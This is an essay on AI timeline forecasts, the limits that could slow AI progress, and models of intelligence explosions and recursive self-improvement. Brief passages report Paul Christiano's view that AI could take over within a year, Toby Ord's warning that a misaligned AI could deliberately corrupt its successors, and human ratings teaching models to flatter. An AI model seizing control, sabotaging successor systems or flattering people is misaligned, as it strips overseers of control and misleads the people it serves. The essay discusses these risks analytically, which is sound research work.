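Around the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later, mostly because it had corrected its own calculations. Disappointing progress in AI accounted for much less of the change. *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the old and new versions of the group's model with typical settings and finds that the date for full automation of coding moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming. The old version had ignored that improvements get harder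 to find, and it contained a programming error. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about another.

New evidence played a larger part in April 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised measurements and the results of three new models, which led Kokotajlo to shorten the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

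By August the group had grown uneasy about relying on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate labour uplift, meaning how many times more productive AI makes a programmer. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to 20. The excess over 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. If it doubles every five months, it would reach 19 in May 2028. This target is easier to define, but the starting point is disputed. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4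 to September 2027.

The group also checked its original scenario against events and judged that they were moving 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. Individual predictions varied widely around this average. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that China had not merged its AI projects as predicted for mid-2026, and that public attention to AI, as measured by the survey it used, had grown much less than expected. The blog Second Thoughts had earlier objected that, by the group's own estimate, AI was providing only 17% of the predicted uplift, and that benchmarks and data centres were raising the overall score. A reply there pointed out that the revenue of leading AI companies had since exceeded the scenario's figures.

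The largest change came in November, when Lifland and colleagues began to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Their main reason was METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress. Even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. Several other calculations by the group gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is limited evidence because most of them use data from Anthropic, including its employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, and several will be wrong together if those data are misleading.

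The group's forecast date moved five years later because of modelling choices, and then about three years earlier within months, so it should have a wide margin of error. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an automated coder still ran from June 2027 to October 2070. These reversals do not show that the group is careless, since it published its reasons and corrected its mistakes, which lets outsiders see what went wrong.

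### What other forecasters are dating

Many prominent forecasts now mention 2027 or 2028, but for different events. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, distinguishes between the date when AI reaches some level of ability, the date when it changes the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer matter. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass the point of no return during 2027. He also thinks some people overreacted to METR's report after ignoring months of similar evidence.

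Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives the most alarming date. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months on the present course, and he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. This is a warning about what could happen rather than a median forecast, but it is still striking because Christiano was known for arguing that AI's final rise would be gradual. Geoffrey Hinton seems to expect the danger of losing control to come later, since he attributes all of the short-term risk to misuse.

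Google DeepMind founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis use different standards in their forecasts of human-level AI. Since 2001, Legg has given even odds that it will arrive by 2028, and his present standard is minimal AGI. Hassabis has also said it could arrive by 2028, but he means full AGI, which is much more demanding. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028 and full AGI in 2035, Legg would be right and Hassabis would have been much too optimistic.

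Small changes in wording can matter even more. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for automating every occupation. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

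Some forecasts were plainly too early. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Vernor Vinge's deadline passed in 2023. Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached less than half of that. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this prediction to be clearly refuted by the middle of that year, although it also expects AI to be doing a full day of an engineer's work more often than not by then.

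Other forecasts look too late. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train something like a human brain, and from this got a median date of 2050 for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were good. But a retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* found that she had expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to a 4-fold and a 243-fold improvement, respectively.

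Lifland's forecasts show a similar pattern. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median forecast for AGI as 2060 as of 2021, 2050 as of 2022 and 2038 as of the start of 2024. Kokotajlo had already moved to about 2030 by late 2020. Even forecasters who allowed for fast progress have underestimated it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median guess that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about half of that in February of that year.

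Legg's forecast and Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029 look much better than they once did, but neither date has arrived, so we can't yet conclude that the people with the earliest dates were right. People also remember a bold forecast from 2000 mainly when it still seems plausible. Moravec used much the same method, comparing computers with the brain, and his later estimate was decades after his first.

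Short-range forecasts are easier to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half the group expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
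| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, except in hacking, but predicted AI's effects on the world badly. Revenue grew almost twice as much as they expected, which counts against the view that benchmark gains have had little practical value. Public concern hardly changed. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so a forecaster's skill at predicting next year's scores gives little reason to trust their long-range date over someone else's.

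## Limits that could slow progress

A forecast that extends a trend assumes that the trend's causes will continue. AI has improved because companies have trained models with more compute and data, and researchers have found better methods. Any of these could run short.

### Compute

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, down from about sixfold growth in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

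Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, explain why this would matter. A company uses some of its compute to train models and some to run experiments, which lead to better algorithms. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on the training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

The algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute used for experiments, E:

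dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Because β is positive, each 1% improvement takes more experimenting than the last, so A can grow at a steady rate only if E also keeps growing. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. The researchers derive from this that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving one halves the other.

For example, compute that quadruples every year doubles every six months. If it doubled only once a year, a horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight. The horizon would then take about 43 months, instead of 22, to grow from Claude Mythos Preview's four hours to a working month.

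Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth in compute slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. More demanding targets are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after compute growth slows.

The researchers also tested part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. More training compute lengthened the horizon at a similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Two families are not much evidence, and the researchers don't call the result decisive. Their theory assumes that compute is the only bottleneck in AI research. If AI could improve its own algorithms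 quickly without more chips, the forecast would fail.

Horizons have grown faster since 2023, even though growth in chip sales slowed from 2.6 doublings a year to 1.3. One likely reason is that the leading companies have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the total at the end of that year.

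A share can't grow indefinitely. If the two companies started with 20% and kept quadrupling their compute while the world's merely tripled, after *t* years they would have

20% × (4/3)^t

This reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did. Epoch AI calculates that this would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the present US economy. That is feasible only if AI has made the economy grow dramatically faster by then.

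Slower growth would not halt progress, however. A company that spends the same amount each year still adds to its stock of chips, the chips improve, and researchers can keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute. Newer chips are also especially good at running agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power itself.

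A company can also make progress sooner than it otherwise would through one unusually large jump in compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd suspects that Anthropic did this with Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. Nobody can make models five times larger every few months, so part of the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may have been a one-off.

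### Electricity and money

According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity in late 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. OpenAI expects to have at least ten gigawatts of its own in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. American grids may struggle to supply such growth. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the operator of the main Texas grid expects a shortfall in summer 2028, and that PJM, the country's largest grid operator, could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand.

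Epoch AI nevertheless considers power less of a bottleneck than most people think. A company with billions of dollars' worth of idle chips has good reason to pay a premium for electricity or generate its own. Construction has not visibly slowed. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the tighter limits on chip production in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit.

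Funding could run out more suddenly than electricity, because investors can change their minds within weeks. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. They therefore increasingly depend on reserves and outside finance. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

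Anthropic's accounts are more encouraging than the headlines about them. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and has spending commitments of about $895 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. These commitments run to 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. About $70 billion is due within a year. That is roughly a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion every three months, and Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

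The company made the loss largely because it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute to meet demand it couldn't otherwise supply, which suggests a shortage of chips, not a lack of demand. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* calculates that Anthropic still earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute. But its revenue growth has slowed sharply, and it would have to nearly triple its present rate of revenue to meet its 2028 target. If Anthropic and its rivals fall well short of their targets, they will probably have to cut their orders for chips, and Whitfill and colleagues' rule suggests that capabilities would then improve more slowly.

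### Training data and the pretraining plateau

Language models also need text, and people write it far more slowly than companies add chips. Once a developer has used most of the good text available, a bigger network has less new text to learn from. Many people thought this limit had already begun to slow progress in 2024. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, said the industry had recognised that year that pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, had "hit a wall". More data, larger networks and more compute were bringing diminishing returns.

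Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers a less fundamental explanation. Companies lacked the capacity for much larger training runs, and training an existing model to reason through problems gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and would matter again once the easy gains in reasoning ran out.

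In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that bear on this dispute. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of the company's models. This is the average of the same error that training reduces, −log *p*, measured on material the model has not seen, so a lower score is better. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the token that came next (a word or piece of a word) a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%.

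| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The numbers look close, but the model makes such a prediction for every token. Pachocki thinks small improvements in the average bring large new abilities, though he concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

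Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception. Scores improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, and an unreleased model scores even higher. OpenAI attributes the 2026 gains mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI's own contributions.

If the graph is right, sceptics were right that pretraining had stalled, at least at OpenAI. But the longest tasks that AI could complete grew from minutes to hours during that time, because reasoning training made up for the stall. Todd notes that the faster trend in Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks began in early 2024, just when people were saying that pretraining had stalled.

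The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI has only a small amount of unseen data to test on. Error may also come from a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method produced 8% fewer tokens from the same text, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would then get a worse score, 0.99 instead of 0.91. Left uncorrected, a change of that size would hide an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and part of the apparent plateau would be due to the new tokens.

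But the change of tokens came two years before the gains of 2026, so it can't explain them. Microsoft also measured one of its own models on OpenAI's data with the same tokens. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, so the measurement at least works on another company's model.

A more serious reason for caution is that the data consist of OpenAI's internal code, and better prediction of code doesn't necessarily mean equally better prediction of a medical history or a negotiation. The score also omits everything a model gains from later training. It can't fall to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, but nobody knows how low it can go. The renewed gains show that a shortage of text had not set a firm ceiling by 2026, but not how much room for improvement remains.

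### Work that is hard to check

Reasoning training kept AI improving through the plateau, but it works best where a computer can tell whether an answer is correct. Suppose a training run needs a million graded attempts. A program can test a million pieces of code cheaply. Paying experts $100 an hour to spend half an hour on each of a million legal briefs would cost $50 million. Nobody could grade a million business strategies, because it might take years to learn whether each one had worked.

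Training feedback can be flawed as well as expensive. Human ratings can teach a model to flatter, and if developers use another model as the grader, the model being trained learns the grader's mistakes.

In July 2025, Brookings observed that the gains from reasoning were largely confined to science, mathematics, logic and coding. This pattern has partly persisted. METR found in November 2026 that models that can prove famous theorems still do worse on tasks that call for judgement. Skill may not carry over fully between two fields even when computers can check the work in both. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

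Yet AI has also improved in fields without answer keys. Its success rate on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, has risen steeply. Models can use programming to practise planning, using tools and noticing their own errors, which are useful skills in nearly any job. The evidence suggests that AI lags in work that is hard to judge, but it is too early to tell whether the lag will grow or shrink.

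This limit may also do little to slow AI research. A computer can calculate log-perplexity, so an AI that proposes a change to pretraining can run an experiment to find out whether the change helped. Choosing which large and expensive experiments to run takes more judgement.

### Whether the method is missing something

Some critics think more compute and better feedback will not be enough because language models are the wrong kind of system. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

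Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Jacob Browning wrote in a 2023 paper, quoted by Brookings, that "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". They thought that AI should learn about the world directly, not through words about it. Taken literally, their prediction has not failed, because today's leading models also learn from images, and by trying actions in software and seeing what happens. But anyone who inferred that systems built around a language model could not do original intellectual work was wrong, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis demonstrates. LeCun's 2024 forecast that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades" remains open.

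Gary Marcus had long predicted that the gains from making models bigger would fade, and he favours combining neural networks with symbolic systems, which are programs that manipulate explicit rules. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Cal Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* cites that verdict and asks whether AI was about as good as it would be for a while. OpenAI's measurements support Marcus about pretraining up to that point, but AI soon improved further, and the wider pessimism about progress lasted only months. Marcus has since argued against drawing strong conclusions from METR's graph, which is a narrower and more defensible claim. He could also point out that Claude's proof relied on Lean, a symbolic system, although Lean only checked the steps that a neural network had found.

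In 2019, François Chollet distinguished skill from the ability to learn, which implied that models would fail at tasks unlike those in their training. Frontier models did fail ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but Astra's results in September suggest that such a weakness does not last long once developers have a test for it.

Brookings lists other gaps that researchers saw in 2025, including long-term planning, memory, and learning continually after training. Planning has improved a great deal, but Demis Hassabis still counts memory and continual learning among the things AI lacks. These may well require a new idea, so the survey's majority, which was asked about *current* approaches, could be right. Reasoning training was itself a departure from simply making models bigger. The need for another new idea would delay progress only until someone finds it, and thousands of well-funded researchers are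 looking. The same commentary said in 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research at a technician's level. Little more than a year later, OpenAI was publishing the success rates of agents on its own research tasks.

### Where the curve bends

A more general objection is that exponential growth never lasts. A Brookings commentary discusses a popular illustration in which someone fills Lake Michigan by doubling the amount of water every 18 months. After 60 years almost no water is visible, after 80 there are 40 feet of it, and five years later the lake is full. The commentary calls such analogies misleading because growth in a finite system has to stop. That is true, but the lake is also finite, and the doubling continues until it is full.

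The difficulty is that growth towards a limit looks exponential until the limit is fairly close. In the simplest model of such growth, the S-shaped logistic curve, a quantity *y* with a ceiling L grows at the rate

r × (1 − y/L)

where *r* is the rate it would have with no ceiling. Suppose that AI's ability is now 1 on some scale. If the ceiling is 100, ability is growing at 99% of the unlimited rate, and if the ceiling is 10,000, at 99.99%. No measurement of AI is precise enough to detect that difference, when the range of uncertainty for a single model's time horizon can span nearly four doublings.

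But the difference matters a lot later. If replacing the best human researchers takes an ability of 50, progress will have slowed by half when AI reaches that level under the lower ceiling, but by only 0.5% under the higher one. If the ceiling is 40, AI will never reach that level without a new method. Exponential growth ends in all three cases, so knowing that it must end doesn't help us work out which case we are in.

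## How AI could speed up its own development

Most forecasts take the supply of researchers as given, but under recursive self-improvement, AI would do more and more of the research itself.

### Good's argument

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, introduced the argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and reasoned roughly as follows:

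1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good saw this as a reason to hurry. He opens his paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine.

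The third step follows almost directly from the definition, although building a machine also takes factories and experiments. The fourth step, which Good left implicit, is much less certain. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, and each later improvement is half as large as the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good's premises therefore don't justify his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

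The loop can also start well before AI surpasses humans. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI adds to the effective research workforce as it gets better and faster, and the larger workforce then produces better AI. Other technologies have had such loops without explosive growth. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. Whether the AI loop leads to an explosion depends on how much each round adds compared with how much harder the next round is.

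### A simple model

The number r summarizes this comparison. It is how many times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort to date doubles. Quality can mean the amount of useful work that AI does with a given amount of compute.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of quality then requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous doubling. But the AI workforce is now twice as productive, so the time required changes by a factor of

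2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but a doubled workforce can do it in about 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, so even a doubled workforce needs about 1.35 times as long.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
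| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 39 months |
| Total time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) | 40 months | 10 years | 53 years |

With r = 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. In theory, the software then becomes infinitely good. With r = 0.7, AI keeps improving, but each improvement takes longer than the one before. The dividing line is r = 1, where growth is exponential.

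The usual reason to expect a low r is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers can make each discovery only once, and they tend to make the easy ones first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

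### Why the curve cannot reach infinity

In the first case, the twenty-first doubling would take less than nine hours. Designing and training a better large model takes months, so the formula must stop applying well before then.

Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the standard equations leave out the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI to its improved successor. The equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. But a new model can't help with research until it is finished.

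If every generation of AI takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so AI might improve very quickly, but its total improvement by that date would still be finite. Infinite improvement by a given date would require generation times to shrink so fast that their sum is finite. For example, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, imagined in 1985 that AI would take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. When generation times shrink like this, improvement becomes infinite even if each generation adds only the same fixed amount.

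Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations of AI can approach zero. Developers can improve the software around a model in seconds, but these improvements are a small part of what makes AI better at research, and their gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. Improving the first stage of training takes months, and replacing current chipmaking technology could take decades.

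Even with a minimum generation time, growth could be extreme. If each generation doubles software quality and takes at least a month, the process would reach that minimum after about 38 months in the r = 2 case. From then on, quality would double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold a year, until something else stopped it.

Other factors would still limit how fast AI could improve itself. The training data may lack information that AI needs, neural networks may be far from the best possible use of a chip, and even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments. Ord therefore thinks progress could plausibly go through several phases. It would start at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the time between AI generations, settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. Nobody knows how high that final level would be. It could be far above human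 ability or not much beyond the AI that started the process.

Whether AI progress would accelerate without limit matters less than it may seem, because progress could be dangerous even at a steady pace. If AI made progress ten times as fast, people would face a decade's worth of new abilities every year. Ord also warns that one misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

### Davidson's model and the estimates of r

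Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written several influential papers on the subject with colleagues, models a world in which AI can already do research as well as people. The amount of AI labour is then the available compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. As Ord sets out the model, efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort, since doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles their output. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute stays fixed, progress accelerates when r = λ/β is greater than 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. The simple formula gives 0.89 because it ignores duplication. Including duplication makes an explosion slower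 but doesn't change the threshold of r = 1.

Ord calls the process in this model a labour explosion. As AI becomes cheaper to run, a company has more and more artificial researchers, but they need not become more intelligent. He suggests that the model may be a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, has the opposite worry, that models of this type treat quality and quantity as interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and his own model separates quality from quantity.

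Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli compares his result with estimates by Davidson and Tom Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last column of the table gives the simple formula's result for each central estimate, assuming the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Estimate | Based on | Central r | Range | Time to infinity on paper |
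|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Never |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 23 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 9 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 7.5 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.6 years |

Another paper, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, gives only a range, from 1 to 4. Four of the five ranges in the table include values on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from the data whether an explosion is possible. The last column also shows that r can exceed 1 without anything dramatic happening soon. If r is 1.07, ten doublings would take a little over eight years, compared with ten years if growth were exponential.

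But these times are proportional to how long the first doubling takes. A company that automated its research might suddenly have a far larger workforce. If this cut the first doubling from a year to a month, Tadepalli's 23 years would become 23 months. The speed of an explosion therefore depends as much on the labour AI adds at the start as on r.

Tadepalli's figure is the ratio of two growth rates that are close together. He estimates that software efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. The staff growth is fairly well known, but the efficiency growth is not. One study of the prices of running open models implies a 3.2-fold improvement each year. Another study, which counts only improvements that help models of every size, implies about 9%. With the same staff growth, the first study's estimate would give an r of 1.36 and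 the second's about 0.1.

### Human steps and scarce compute

An explosion also requires AI to take over enough of the research. People will have to keep doing the tasks that are harder to automate, and as AI speeds up everything else, those tasks will take up a growing share of the total time.

In Tadepalli's model, if AI does a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can increase research output by at most a factor of

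1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If it can't do so at all (σ = 0), automating 90% of the tasks allows at most a tenfold increase, because the human researchers can put ten times as much effort into the remaining 10%. With Tadepalli's main estimate of σ = 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. The slowest human step therefore sets the pace, but how strict a limit it sets depends on a number that researchers know only roughly.

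For an explosion to happen, the share of tasks left to humans must also keep shrinking fast enough. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of its tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, though he attributes only 46% of recent growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more compute. His main estimate of the return from automation is 3.45, well above the 1 that an explosion must exceed. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, so efficiency is more likely to be what prevents an explosion. If AI could do more tasks without becoming cheaper to run, a company would only spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

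When Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and his data come from different periods. The more useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

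His model omits researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which may be the most serious obstacle. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month. A thousand times as many AI researchers would still have only 100 experiments to share. They could choose better ones, find errors before a run starts, and learn more from small trials. If all this tripled the value of each experiment, progress would be only three times as fast. This is a weaker, digital form of the bottleneck that Luuk describes.

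How far thought can replace compute is an open empirical question. Estimates in a 2025 study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu range from no substitution to easy substitution, depending on how they set up the analysis. Research can't accelerate for long without more chips if there is no substitution, but a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion if substitution is easy.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out two things that would make an explosion more likely. In the model, AI never automates all of the research, and better-than-human judgement about which experiments to run counts only as greater efficiency. If a company's AI chose experiments much better than its best scientists do, the company would get more from the same chips, which would partly answer the objection about compute.

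### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that it "rests on undersupported growth assumptions" and that its leading philosophical defenders have not supplied the missing support.

Thorstad's targets include Nick Bostrom, who uses "recalcitrance" to mean how hard it is to make a system more intelligent. Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance could fall rapidly as a system improves, citing the historical pace of progress in hardware and software, which he takes to mean that intelligence has doubled every 18 months. According to the EA Forum's *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad replies that better hardware has brought diminishing returns in intelligence over the past fifty years, so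 recalcitrance has probably been rising. The reply is persuasive against Bostrom's figure, because anything that doubles every 18 months grows about ten-billion-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers have become ten billion times more intelligent.

Whether returns diminish depends partly on the scale used to measure progress. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which ranks players. The scale is logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. The same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. There is no agreed scale for intelligence in general, so neither Bostrom's doubling nor Thorstad's diminishing returns is a straightforward fact about the past. Estimates of r avoid some of this difficulty because they measure efficiency at a fixed level of performance.

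Diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion either. Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* quotes economists who find that research productivity is "falling sharply" across the economy. It also cites a reply by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still accelerate if the returns to finding ideas diminish slowly enough, which in the simple model means that r is above 1. Human research has needed more and more people to sustain its pace, and its discoveries do little to increase the number of researchers. AI research could be different because a discovery that halves the cost of running AI immediately doubles the number of artificial researchers.

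Thorstad could accept all of this, since his main complaint is that evidence is missing. The estimates published since then provide some, but their central values range from 0.83 to 1.89, with wide uncertainty around each, so they don't justify either confidence in the sudden explosion he attacks or dismissal of it. His argument is also compatible with a slower or smaller acceleration, which could still make AI much more capable than people within a few years.

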